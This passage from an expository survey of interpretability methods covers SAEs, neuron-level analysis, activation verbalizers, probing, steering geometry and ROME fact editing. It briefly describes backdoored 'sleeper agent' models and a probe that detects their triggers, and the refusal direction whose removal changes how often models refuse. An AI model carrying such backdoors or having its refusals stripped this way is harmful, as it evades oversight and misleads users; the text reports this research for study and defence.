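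The causal benchmark resembles the California swap that Lindsey and colleagues made on the Dallas prompt. Such a swap can evidently succeed even when the units are partly arbitrary. The California swap is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku used information about the state, but weaker evidence that the model's computation divides into the same units as the transcoder's features. Lindsey and colleagues' test was harder than the benchmark, though, because they fixed their groups of features beforehand, while the benchmark learns which features to transfer.

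Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) write in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that SAEs, probing and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. The analysis identified points in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. It had tested a great many points without correcting for their number, so some passed by chance. An untrained network still carries information about its input, so an SAE may find a unit in it that responds to "Dallas". That label would accurately describe the text the unit responds to, but not anything the network had learned.

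Meloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would test it against an explicit alternative account of the computation and report how uncertain they are. For the "Texas" features, they might repeat the whole procedure on 100 copies of the model with random weights. If 30 copies produced an equally good score, the original score would be weak evidence for the explanation. Meloux and colleagues also stress identifiability, or whether the data could be enough to determine a single explanation. If two circuits fit every possible measurement of a given kind equally well, more measurements of that kind can't distinguish between them.

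### The return to neurons

If learned features are this hard to validate, the model's own neurons look more attractive. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for circuits as SAE features. The automated method ADAG, which steered clusters of neurons on the Dallas prompt, also works without learned features.

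Most recent models use a kind of neuron with two inputs:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the input to the MLP layer, g and u are the neuron's weight vectors, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The neuron adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is a third fixed vector. Since a can be strongly positive or strongly negative, the neuron can push the stream in either of two opposite directions. Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, call each sign a "pole" and count the two separately. A neuron that does one thing when a is positive and something unrelated when a is negative therefore counts as two clean poles.

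*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 Goodfire essay by Cammarata, estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

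The new figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata acknowledges that it depends on thresholds, such as how weak an activation can be and still count. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The figure also depends on what counts as "one thing", for instance whether closely related idioms in two languages do. Cammarata regards the percentage as a rough indication and cares more about why things share a neuron. He sees neurons that branch out from one meaning to neighboring ones, rather than the arbitrary mixtures that superposition predicts. One that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

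The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer tests. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer consists of many small "experts" and a router sends each token to a few of them. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of expert neuron activations on each forward pass, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by 2.9 percent. They then traced what drives each neuron and how later parts of the model use its output, and grouped these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that far outweighed the others.

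AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron by running experiments on it. Using the description, a judge model predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. This test was easy because the comparison passages were random text, which seldom mentions Colorado and so is easy to rule out for a Colorado neuron. A harder test used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the real values with the simulated ones undid 73 percent of the restorable damage from removing the neuron. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which is difficult to do with a wrong description.

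The sparsity result looks less impressive across other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9 percent. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In the model that Goodfire tested, the same limit requires keeping about 18 percent of active neurons, counting an always-active expert that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. A sparse set of neurons can therefore still be too large to read, though these figures cover all of a model's predictions, and explaining one answer should take far fewer neurons.

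Goodfire's results may also depend on the text used for testing. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that interpretability matters most for unexpected behavior, and calls for tests on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns that a model must learn within the prompt. The post also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behavior better than just reading the prompt does. High accuracy on ordinary text doesn't show that neuron descriptions meet this standard.

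Both sides may be partly right about superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that it occurs in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much interference and the residual stream needs compression more. In GPT-2 XL, for example, 307,200 MLP neurons across 48 layers all write into the same 1,600-dimensional residual stream. If Linsefors is right, interpretable MLP neurons would not make the residual stream interpretable too, and researchers would still need another tool for it.

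### Reading activations as words

One such tool, the logit lens, uses the model's vocabulary as its set of labels. It multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer by the unembedding matrix, as if the model ended there, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. On the Dallas prompt, "Texas" might rank high in a middle layer and "Austin" only near the end. The method needs no training, but it relies on middle layers using the same coordinates as the last one. If they don't, the list may be meaningless even when the information is present.

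The Jacobian lens, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in mid-2026, takes the later layers into account. For each token in the vocabulary, it finds the direction in the residual stream that most increases the model's probability of producing that token later on. This direction comes from the gradient of the token's logit with respect to the residual stream:

direction for token t = ∂(logit of t) / ∂h

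The gradients for all tokens together form a matrix called a Jacobian. If the later layers left the stream unchanged, the gradient for "Texas" would be that token's row of the unembedding matrix, and the two lenses would give the same result. Neuronpedia offers ready-made Jacobian lenses for 36 models, the largest of which is Llama 70B. *Francisco Ferreira da Silva's Shortform* reports that others have replicated many of the key results in Qwen3.6-27B.

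Single tokens are a limited vocabulary, and much of what a model computes may never be close to becoming a word. Viswanath quotes the lens's inventors as saying it accounts for less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude. In experiments on Llama 70B, Viswanath found that the part of a concept vector the lens misses still affected the model, even when the model denied that anyone had inserted a concept.

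The lens also helps researchers interpret neurons. Each neuron always adds a multiple of one fixed vector, so they can read that vector through the lens to see which words the neuron promotes. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) does this for a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active both for a password-cracking tool and for the fourth Gospel. The two inputs share only their output, "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper. An earlier automated description, based on when the neuron fires, didn't mention John.

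Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. This is a share of cases, not of neurons, so it can't be used to check Cammarata's 90 percent. Because it concerns outputs, it also doesn't contradict the older finding that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, as the "John" neuron plainly does. The lens might also miss a second effect that has no matching word.

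A readable neuron also accounts for only a small part of a complex behavior. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, although those neurons generally stood for related concepts. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

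### Natural language autoencoders

A written description can express more than a list of tokens. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains pairs of language models to translate activations into English and back. One model, the activation verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one word of its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the activation reconstructor, receives only this text and predicts the original activation from it.

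Both start as copies of the model under study, with the reconstructor cut off at the layer in question. Without preparation the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained both on text that Claude Opus 4.5 had written. They had asked it to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. Joint training then repeats these steps:

1. Take an activation h from the model as it reads some text.
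2. Have the verbalizer write one or more explanations z.
3. Have the reconstructor turn each explanation into an estimate ĥ.
4. Adjust the reconstructor to bring ĥ closer to h, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer more likely to write explanations with a small error ‖h − ĥ‖².

A further penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from its earlier writing. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

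FVE = 1 − (reconstruction error) / (error from always guessing the average activation)

If these errors are 0.12 and 0.40, FVE is 0.70. The preparatory stage gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

The team tested whether the explanations also became more informative, using five tests in which they could anticipate what the activation should contain, such as a user's occupation. Scores rose during training, though sometimes only a little, as when Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83 to 86 percent on one test. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) used tests closer to auditing, such as whether an explanation reveals that a hint misled the model. Every score improved early in training, but extended training could make some worse.

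Interventions give some causal support for written explanations. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the explanation. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. The model then often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", although the method worked only about half the time. In another experiment, the model gave even numbers when asked for odd ones because its instructions mentioned a reward for even numbers. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd numbers more likely. This is stronger evidence because the edited word isn't the output. However, the behavior was brittle, and the team couldn't reproduce the setup through Anthropic's public interface.

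The explanations also contain false statements at a substantial rate. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred across neighboring tokens were more often true. Researchers can check claims about the passage against its text, but they have no comparable way to check claims about what the model is thinking, which interest them most.

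*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that good reconstruction doesn't show that a description is accurate, because a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. Suppose the verbalizer always wrote "Ohio" for Texas and "Texas" for Ohio. A reconstructor trained alongside it would learn the swap and recover both activations perfectly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. That is evidence against codes based on wording or word order, but the swap between Texas and Ohio would survive translation.

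There is evidence that an explanation can identify an activation without describing it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that explanations from a closely related system by Chalnev picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

 

Some researchers therefore test claims one at a time. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a test that flips a single claim in an explanation and measures how much the reconstruction deteriorates:

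grounding of a claim = quality with the original claim − quality with the claim flipped

If changing "Texas" to "Ohio" doesn't affect the reconstruction, the reconstructor wasn't using that claim. If the reconstruction gets much worse, the reconstructor was using it, but the swapped code above would also pass this test. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* raises this objection to all such audits, because they measure what the two models have encoded together, including any private conventions. Its own test gives the explanation to an outside monitor, which must rank a true account above closely matched false ones.

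Changing the training objective may also help. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that a single best guess of the activation discards information. For example, one explanation might fit activations of exactly −1 or +1, equally often, while another fits a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The best guess is 0 in both cases, with an expected squared error of 1, so both explanations receive the same reward even though the first is much more specific. Their Flow-NLA method rewards the verbalizer for narrowing down the whole distribution of possible activations. Across three families of open models, it kept the gains in usefulness and curbed the growth of false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, so this growth may depend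 on the model or on how researchers count false claims.

Written descriptions also take a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs. The verbalizer then writes about 500 tokens for each activation, which makes it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. SAEs and probes take far less compute to run, and because they are simple operations on the activation, they are less likely to add information that isn't there. A verbalizer is a full language model, so it could infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use its output mainly to suggest hypotheses, including in audits of new models, and check them by other means. They also note that a description of one activation can't show how a model arranges its representations relative to each other.

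## Measuring the geometry of representations

A geometric analysis starts with a table of activations. Researchers run many prompts through the model and save one vector from each, always at the same layer and at a comparable token. For example, they might run 500 prompts that each name an American city through GPT-2 XL and save the residual stream at the last token of the name, which gives a table of 500 rows and 1,600 columns. From the table they can compute directions that separate groups of rows, distances between rows, the number of dimensions the rows spread across, or a curve that runs through them. The researchers supply any labels for the rows, such as "in Texas".

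### Finding a direction

Most of this work relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which every concept has a direction and an activation is roughly a weighted sum of these directions, from a weak version, in which only some concepts are represented this way. The evidence favors the weak version. A concept's direction need not match any single entry of the residual stream, so researchers have to estimate it from data.

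Suppose activations had only two entries and encoded two facts about a city, its size s and whether it is in Texas (t = 1) or not (t = 0):

h = s · (1, 1) + t · (2, 0)

| City | s | t | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, elsewhere | 1 | 0 | (1, 1) |
| Large, elsewhere | 3 | 0 | (3, 3) |
| Small, in Texas | 1 | 1 | (3, 1) |
| Large, in Texas | 3 | 1 | (5, 3) |

The simplest estimate of the "Texas" direction is the difference of means. The Texan cities average (4, 2) and the others (2, 2), so the difference is (2, 0), which is the vector in the formula. This works because both groups have the same mix of sizes. If the Texan cities in the sample were larger on average than the others, the estimate would include some of the size direction.

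But (2, 0) is a poor detector. Its dot product with the small Texan city is 6, and so is its dot product with the large city elsewhere. A logistic probe does better. It estimates

P(Texas) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and training adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. On these four points w ends up close to the direction (1, −1), which cancels out size. With w = (4, −4) and b = −4, the probe gives both Texan cities a probability of 0.98 and the others 0.02. The best direction for reading a concept can therefore differ from the direction that represents it.

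### Steering along a direction

The difference matters when researchers use a direction to change behavior. Steering adds a multiple of a vector to an activation while the model runs:

h̃ = h + αv

Here v is the direction and α sets the strength. Adding (2, 0) to the activation for the small city outside Texas gives (3, 1), the activation for a small Texan city. Adding the probe's direction, (1, −1), gives (2, 0). The probe's confidence that the city is in Texas is the same for both results, but by the formula (2, 0) represents a Texan city of size 0, so adding the probe's direction also changes the size.

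Steering also tests whether a direction affects the model's output. If adding v makes a model name Austin as the state capital when asked about a city in Ohio, and adding a random vector of the same length doesn't, the direction influences the answer. A well-known example is the refusal direction, described by Arditi and colleagues in 2024. They subtracted the average activation on requests a model should accept from the average on requests it refuses, and searched across layers and token positions for the most effective version. Adding or removing this direction strongly changed how often models refused.

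Producing a behavior by steering with a vector is only limited evidence that the model normally uses that direction. Barez and colleagues note that one vector can change several features at once, or produce the behavior through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. A direction that works on one set of prompts may also fail on another.

### Does the model use what a probe reads?

The main objection to probes is that a model may encode information it doesn't use. For example, an activation might still encode which state a city is in after the last computation that used that fact. A flexible probe can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with the model, by memorizing its training examples or exploiting something that merely correlates with the label.

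Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to deal with the second problem. In the city example, researchers would give each city a random label, keep it the same across prompts, and train an identical probe on these labels. They would then compute

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

A probe that scores 95 percent on real states and 60 percent on random ones has a selectivity of 35 points. If a larger probe scores 97 and 92 percent, its selectivity is only 5 points, and memorization could explain most of its accuracy. This is a reason to prefer a simple probe even when a complex one is slightly more accurate.

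A control task tests the probe and leaves open whether the model uses the information. For that, researchers have to intervene. In amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, they remove the component of the activation that lies along the probe's direction and see whether the model gets worse at its task:

h̃ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

With w = (1, −1), the small Texan city moves from (3, 1) to (2, 2) and the large one from (5, 3) to (4, 4), while the other two do not move. The old probe now gives all four the same score, but a new probe could get three of the four right with a boundary between (1, 1) and (2, 2). This is why researchers often repeat the fitting and removal several times. The removal also makes each Texan city look one unit larger. If the model then answered worse, the distorted size information might be the reason, and if it answered just as well, it might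 have a second copy of the removed information elsewhere.

Causal probing by activation patching replaces information instead of removing it. Researchers take only the component along the probe's direction from the "Oakland" prompt's activation, swap it into the "Dallas" prompt's activation, and check whether the answer moves from "Austin" toward "Sacramento". This is a good test of whether the information is sufficient to change the answer, if they pick the right layer and token.

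The objection doesn't matter much for a detector, which only has to separate two kinds of prompt. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues studied "sleeper agent" models, deliberately trained to misbehave when the prompt contained a trigger. They took a difference of means between activations on simple yes-or-no exchanges, such as one asking whether the model was doing something dangerous. The resulting direction separated triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUROC above 99 percent, meaning that a random triggered prompt nearly always scored higher than a random untriggered one. The direction may not work as well on misbehavior that nobody deliberately trained in.

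### Which distances are meaningful?

Researchers often measure how related two directions are by their cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The size and Texas directions in the example, (1, 1) and (2, 0), have a similarity of 0.71, which suggests that the concepts are related even though size and state vary independently. If we describe each city by the pair (s, t) instead, the directions become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their similarity is zero. The model would give the same outputs if its later matrices compensated for this change of coordinates.

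Cosine similarity thus depends on the choice of inner product, the rule that turns two vectors into a number:

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀMb

The usual dot product is the inner product xᵀMy with M set to the identity matrix, but nothing in the model requires that choice. In 2024 Park and others proposed a "causal inner product", which makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently. Adding the resulting male-to-female direction to a representation might change the difference in logits between "king" and "queen" without changing the difference between "king" and "King".

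Logits are not probabilities, though, as Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, point out. With two possible tokens, raising the difference in logits from 0 to 1 takes the favored token's probability from 0.50 to 0.73. Raising it from 9 to 10 adds less than 0.0001. They therefore start from the requirement that two vectors should count as close if they lead to similar output distributions. For the final vector h, which the model multiplies by the unembedding vectors u, this gives a second set of coordinates:

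φ(h) = the sum over all tokens y of P(y | h) u_y

The vector φ is the average unembedding vector, weighted by the model's predictions. Straight lines in h and φ are usually different paths. Halfway between a context that calls for "Paris" and one that calls for "Berlin", the path in h favors words that suit both contexts, such as "the", while the path in φ gives a mixture of the two original distributions.

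Park and colleagues argue that adding a probe's weights to h is a kind of type error, because the weights are a rule for reading h rather than a displacement of it. The toy probe that shrank a city while moving it to Texas shows the same problem. Their alternative, dual steering, adds the weights to φ. They prove that, among all vectors with a given probe score, dual steering finds the one whose output distribution diverges least from the original. If the probe is ideal and the concept separates cleanly from everything else, dual steering also disturbs unrelated predictions least.

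Park and colleagues tested dual steering on Google's Gemma-3-4B and on a model that matches images to text. When they steered a sentence ending in "to build and" toward third-person verbs, ordinary steering gave much of the probability to unrelated words such as "to" along the way, while dual steering moved it from "maintain" to "maintains". Across concepts such as English to French, both methods reached the target, but dual steering preserved the other predictions better. Ordinary steering sometimes did nearly as well when v was a difference of means, as in the toy example. All of this concerns the last layer, where the link to probabilities is direct. Most steering happens in middle layers, and Park and colleagues leave open how their geometry applies there.

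### Counting dimensions

Researchers can also summarize a table of activations without labels. Principal component analysis divides the table's variance among perpendicular components, ordered from the most variance to the least. The variance along each component is an eigenvalue of the table's covariance matrix. If the eigenvalues are 4, 1 and 1, the first component accounts for 67 percent of the variance.

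Two common measures turn this list into a single number. The participation ratio is

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ² = (4 + 1 + 1)² / (16 + 1 + 1) = 36 / 18 = 2

Effective rank uses each eigenvalue's share of the total, p = λ / Σλ:

ER = exp(−Σ p ln p) ≈ 2.4

Both would equal 3 if the variance were spread evenly over the three components and 1 if it all lay along one of them. Chakraborty and colleagues divide each by the number of eigenvalues, so the maximum is 1.

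They computed these measures for eight open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Qwen-3B and Mistral-7B had similar accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but Qwen-3B's activations were much more compact. Both measures dipped in the middle layers of all eight models. Models with lower values tended to do better on three benchmarks, but none of these correlations was statistically significant. Larger models also tended to have lower values, so size could explain part of the pattern.

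The eigenvalues and participation ratio contain no information about meaning. Shuffling the city names attached to the rows would leave both unchanged, even if it put Dallas next to Cleveland instead of Houston. These measures also don't determine the shape the points form. Seven points evenly spaced around a circle have a participation ratio of 2, and so does a solid round disk of points.

### Circles

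In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for features that need more than one dimension, which they defined as features that can't be split into two parts that vary independently or never occur together. They expected a sparse autoencoder to cover a circle with many similar directions, so they grouped the directions of existing autoencoders by cosine similarity and rebuilt activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay around a circle in calendar order, and so did the months.

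They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the 49 weekday questions and 143 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B did similarly. For weekdays, Engels and colleagues trained a probe to map the activation at the day's name to

(cos(2πd / 7), sin(2πd / 7))

where d numbers the days from 0 to 6. They replaced this point with another day's and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In early layers this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation.

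The circle therefore carries the starting day in a form that later layers use. This doesn't show that the model adds days by rotating around the circle. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly. Feucht and others concluded in 2026 that Llama solves such problems with base-10 addition.

### The curve that counts characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025), from Anthropic, gives a more complete account of how a model uses a curved representation. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track the number of characters in the current line, although it receives only tokens. The researchers removed the line breaks from prose and reinserted them at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model usually predicted the breaks correctly.

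A linear probe can predict a quantity accurately even when the model does not store it along a straight line. One probe predicted the character count after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. But when the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and capturing 95 percent of their variance took six components.

A curve lets the model keep 150 counts well separated at similar vector lengths, whereas on a straight line they would have to sit very close together or stretch over a huge range of lengths. Attention heads can also rotate a curve with an ordinary matrix. Some heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up, slightly offset, with the curve for the line width, and they attend strongly to the previous line break when the end of the line is near. Several heads with different offsets together give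 a precise estimate of the space left. Later in the model, the space left and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

Interventions support this account. Removing the six-dimensional subspace hurt predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. Gurnee and colleagues also took a line of 42 characters and replaced the average activation for that count with the average for other counts. This changed whether the model broke the line.

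It is less clear how far the result generalizes. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, tested four other ordered quantities, such as bracket depth and indentation, in three open models. They found similar curves where the model could compute the quantity from the identity of nearby tokens. The arrangements were higher-dimensional or incoherent for quantities that required combining information across positions or extracting meaning.

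### Steering along curves

If a concept lies on a curve, adding a straight vector can move an activation through regions where the model's own activations never fall. When the seven weekdays are evenly spaced on a circle, for example, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is 22 percent of the way from the center to the edge.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared straight and curved paths in Llama 3.1 8B, using questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. They averaged the layer-28 activations for each answer, then fitted a smooth curve through the averages and a second curve through the model's output distributions. Distances along the two curves had correlations of 0.99 for weekdays and 0.999 for ages. Straight-line distances between activations correlated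 less well, especially for ages, where the correlation was 0.36.

They then steered at 50 points along each path. On the curved path, probability moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday, but on the straight path it jumped between days that aren't neighbors and sometimes went to unrelated tokens. By Wurgaft and colleagues' measure, outputs on straight paths were 2.8 times as far from the model's normal outputs as those on curved paths. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, report a similar problem when a model predicts numbers from a bell-shaped distribution. When they steered the center from 300 toward 700 in a straight line, the distribution was far too wide by the time the center reached 500.

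Fitting a curve usually requires labeled examples of each value. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) developed a version that doesn't need labeled averages and still reached the intended answers on four arithmetic tasks.

A smooth curve can pass through the seven weekday averages even if the points between them represent nothing. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" on a given day moves the activation slightly toward the previous day, which suggested a continuous representation of time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B in *Spokes, not a Ring*. Clock times moved the weekday activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as much as clock times did.

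In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", steering the weekday halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by about a minute, while an equally large step in a direction off the ring changed it by one to two hours. Prompts expressing uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", didn't fill the gaps between days either. Their activations tended to move toward the center of the ring, staying in line with one of the days.

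The disagreement with Wurgaft and colleagues is partly about layers. Layer 28 is close to the output, so a small change in the activation translates fairly directly into a small change in the logits. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2, the output changed little near each day and abruptly between days. Curved steering can therefore control outputs better without showing that the whole curve is meaningful to the model. Weekdays are also an easy case for finding separate states because there are only seven, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as color for later work.

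### What the measurements cost

Fitting a probe or finding eigenvalues takes far less computation than tracing a circuit. A logistic probe for GPT-2 XL has 1,601 parameters, and collecting the data takes one forward pass per prompt. An attribution graph needs transcoders, which take many GPU-hours to train even for a small model, and a researcher then has to annotate each graph.

Measuring geometry saves less effort if the aim is to explain a mechanism. In the line-breaking study, Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and patching without an attribution graph and made little progress, because they were probing for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly. They then used one to identify the character count and the line width as the relevant quantities. The resulting geometric description was simpler than a long list of interacting features, but they say the approach takes a lot of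 researcher time and is hard to apply to concepts without an obvious numerical scale.

For the Dallas prompt, too, a researcher with a list of cities and their states could train a probe for "Texas" in minutes. But the probe would give no reason to look for "say a capital", a step that Lindsey and colleagues found in the attribution graph.

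## Editing a fact in the weights

Researchers have to change a model's weights to make it place Dallas in Ohio on every later prompt. Most of them treat an MLP layer as a memory that detects a pattern, called the key, and outputs information, called the value.

Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) distinguish two versions of this idea in *KnowledgeDebugger*, which presents a tool for trying out editing methods. In the per-neuron version, each neuron has its own key, the weights that determine when it responds, and its own value, the vector it adds to the residual stream. In the per-layer version, the key is the whole list of neuron values at a token, and the layer's second matrix, W, turns it into a value:

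v = Wk

In GPT-2 XL, k has 6,400 entries and v has 1,600. The editing method ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) uses the per-layer version. At the last token of "Dallas", the neurons in some middle layer have activations k, and the layer adds Wk to the residual stream. If later layers use Wk to place Dallas in Texas, changing W so that the same key retrieves a different value should make the model place Dallas elsewhere.

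### Choosing the key and the value

ROME edits one layer. For GPT-2 XL, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* uses layer 18, the center of the MLP layers' effect in causal tracing.

To find the key, researchers run the model on short texts that end in "Dallas", record the neuron values at the last token of the name, and average them. Each text has a different random opening, since neuron values depend on what comes before the name. Leaving out the openings lowered the method's overall score from 89.2 to 86.1 out of 100.

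They then look for a value v\* that would make the model say "Ohio". They replace the layer's output at "Dallas" with a trial vector z and adjust z by gradient descent, for at most 20 steps, to minimize

L(z) = −log P("Ohio" | "Dallas is in the state of", z) + D(z)

The first term falls as "Ohio" becomes more probable. The second, D(z), penalizes z for changing the model's predictions after "Dallas is a", so that the model still treats Dallas as a city. No weights have changed at this point.

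### Deriving the update

The new matrix W′ has to satisfy W′k = v\*. A great many matrices do, and ROME picks the one that least disturbs the keys already in use. If the columns of K are those keys, the problem is to

minimize ‖(W′ − W)K‖² subject to W′k = v\*

Write Δ for the change W′ − W, and C for KKᵀ. The standard method for constrained minimization (Lagrange multipliers) gives ΔC = Λkᵀ, where Λ is an unknown column vector, and therefore Δ = Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. The constraint requires Δk = v\* − Wk, which fixes Λ and gives the update:

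W′ = W + (v\* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The change is rank-one, meaning it is a column multiplied by a row. In GPT-2 XL, it can alter all 10 million entries of the matrix, but only 8,000 numbers determine it.

Multiplying W′ by any other key x shows what happens to the rest of the memory:

W′x = Wx + s(x)(v\* − Wk), where s(x) = kᵀC⁻¹x / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The number s(x) is the fraction of the edit that applies to x. It is 1 for the edited key and ideally 0 for everything else.

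C measures how heavily ordinary text uses each direction in the space of keys, and multiplying by C⁻¹ shifts the update away from the heavily used directions. Nobody has a list of the facts stored in a model, so the researchers estimated C from 100,000 keys for all kinds of tokens in Wikipedia articles. C therefore limits the edit's average effect on typical text but doesn't protect any particular fact. If the key for Houston closely resembles the key for Dallas, an edit that changes which state Dallas is in may also change the state the model gives for Houston, and C does little to prevent this.

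On 7,500 false statements from CounterFact, a dataset built to test such edits, ROME made GPT-2 XL prefer the new answer almost every time, and for 96 percent of paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects, the model preferred the correct answer 75 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did as well on the edited statements, but the model then preferred the correct answer on similar subjects only 40 percent of the time.

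A model may not process an edited fact the way it processes one learned in training. Benz and colleagues used ROME at layer 17 to change Elon Musk's birthplace to Germany in GPT-2 XL, then read the residual stream with the logit lens. "Germany" was the top token by layer 24. In the unedited model, "South", the start of "South Africa", reached the top only at layer 42. This is a single example, but it suggests that the edit forces the answer early and doesn't just replace one stored birthplace with another.

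### A worked example

Let W and C both be the 2×2 identity matrix, so every key initially retrieves itself. Let k = (1, 0) be the key for Dallas and v\* = (0, 1) be the value for Ohio. Then v\* − Wk = (−1, 1) and the denominator is 1, so the update adds (−1, 1) to the first column of W. The result, W′, has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

The edited key k now retrieves (0, 1), as intended. The key (0, 1) still retrieves itself because it is perpendicular to k. But (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with k, now retrieves (0, 1.4) because 60 percent of the edit also applies to it.

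A different C would have reduced this spillover. If the sample of old keys had ten times as much weight along (0.6, 0.8) as in the perpendicular direction, the spillover onto that key would fall to 9 percent. However, the key (0, 1), which the first version did not affect, would move by 64 percent of the edit in the opposite direction. C mostly shifts interference to directions that are rare in text.

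Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, make the protection strict. They collect the keys to protect in a matrix K₀ and allow only updates that have no effect on them. To do this they multiply the update by a projection matrix P, which removes everything that lies along the protected keys:

ΔPK₀ = 0

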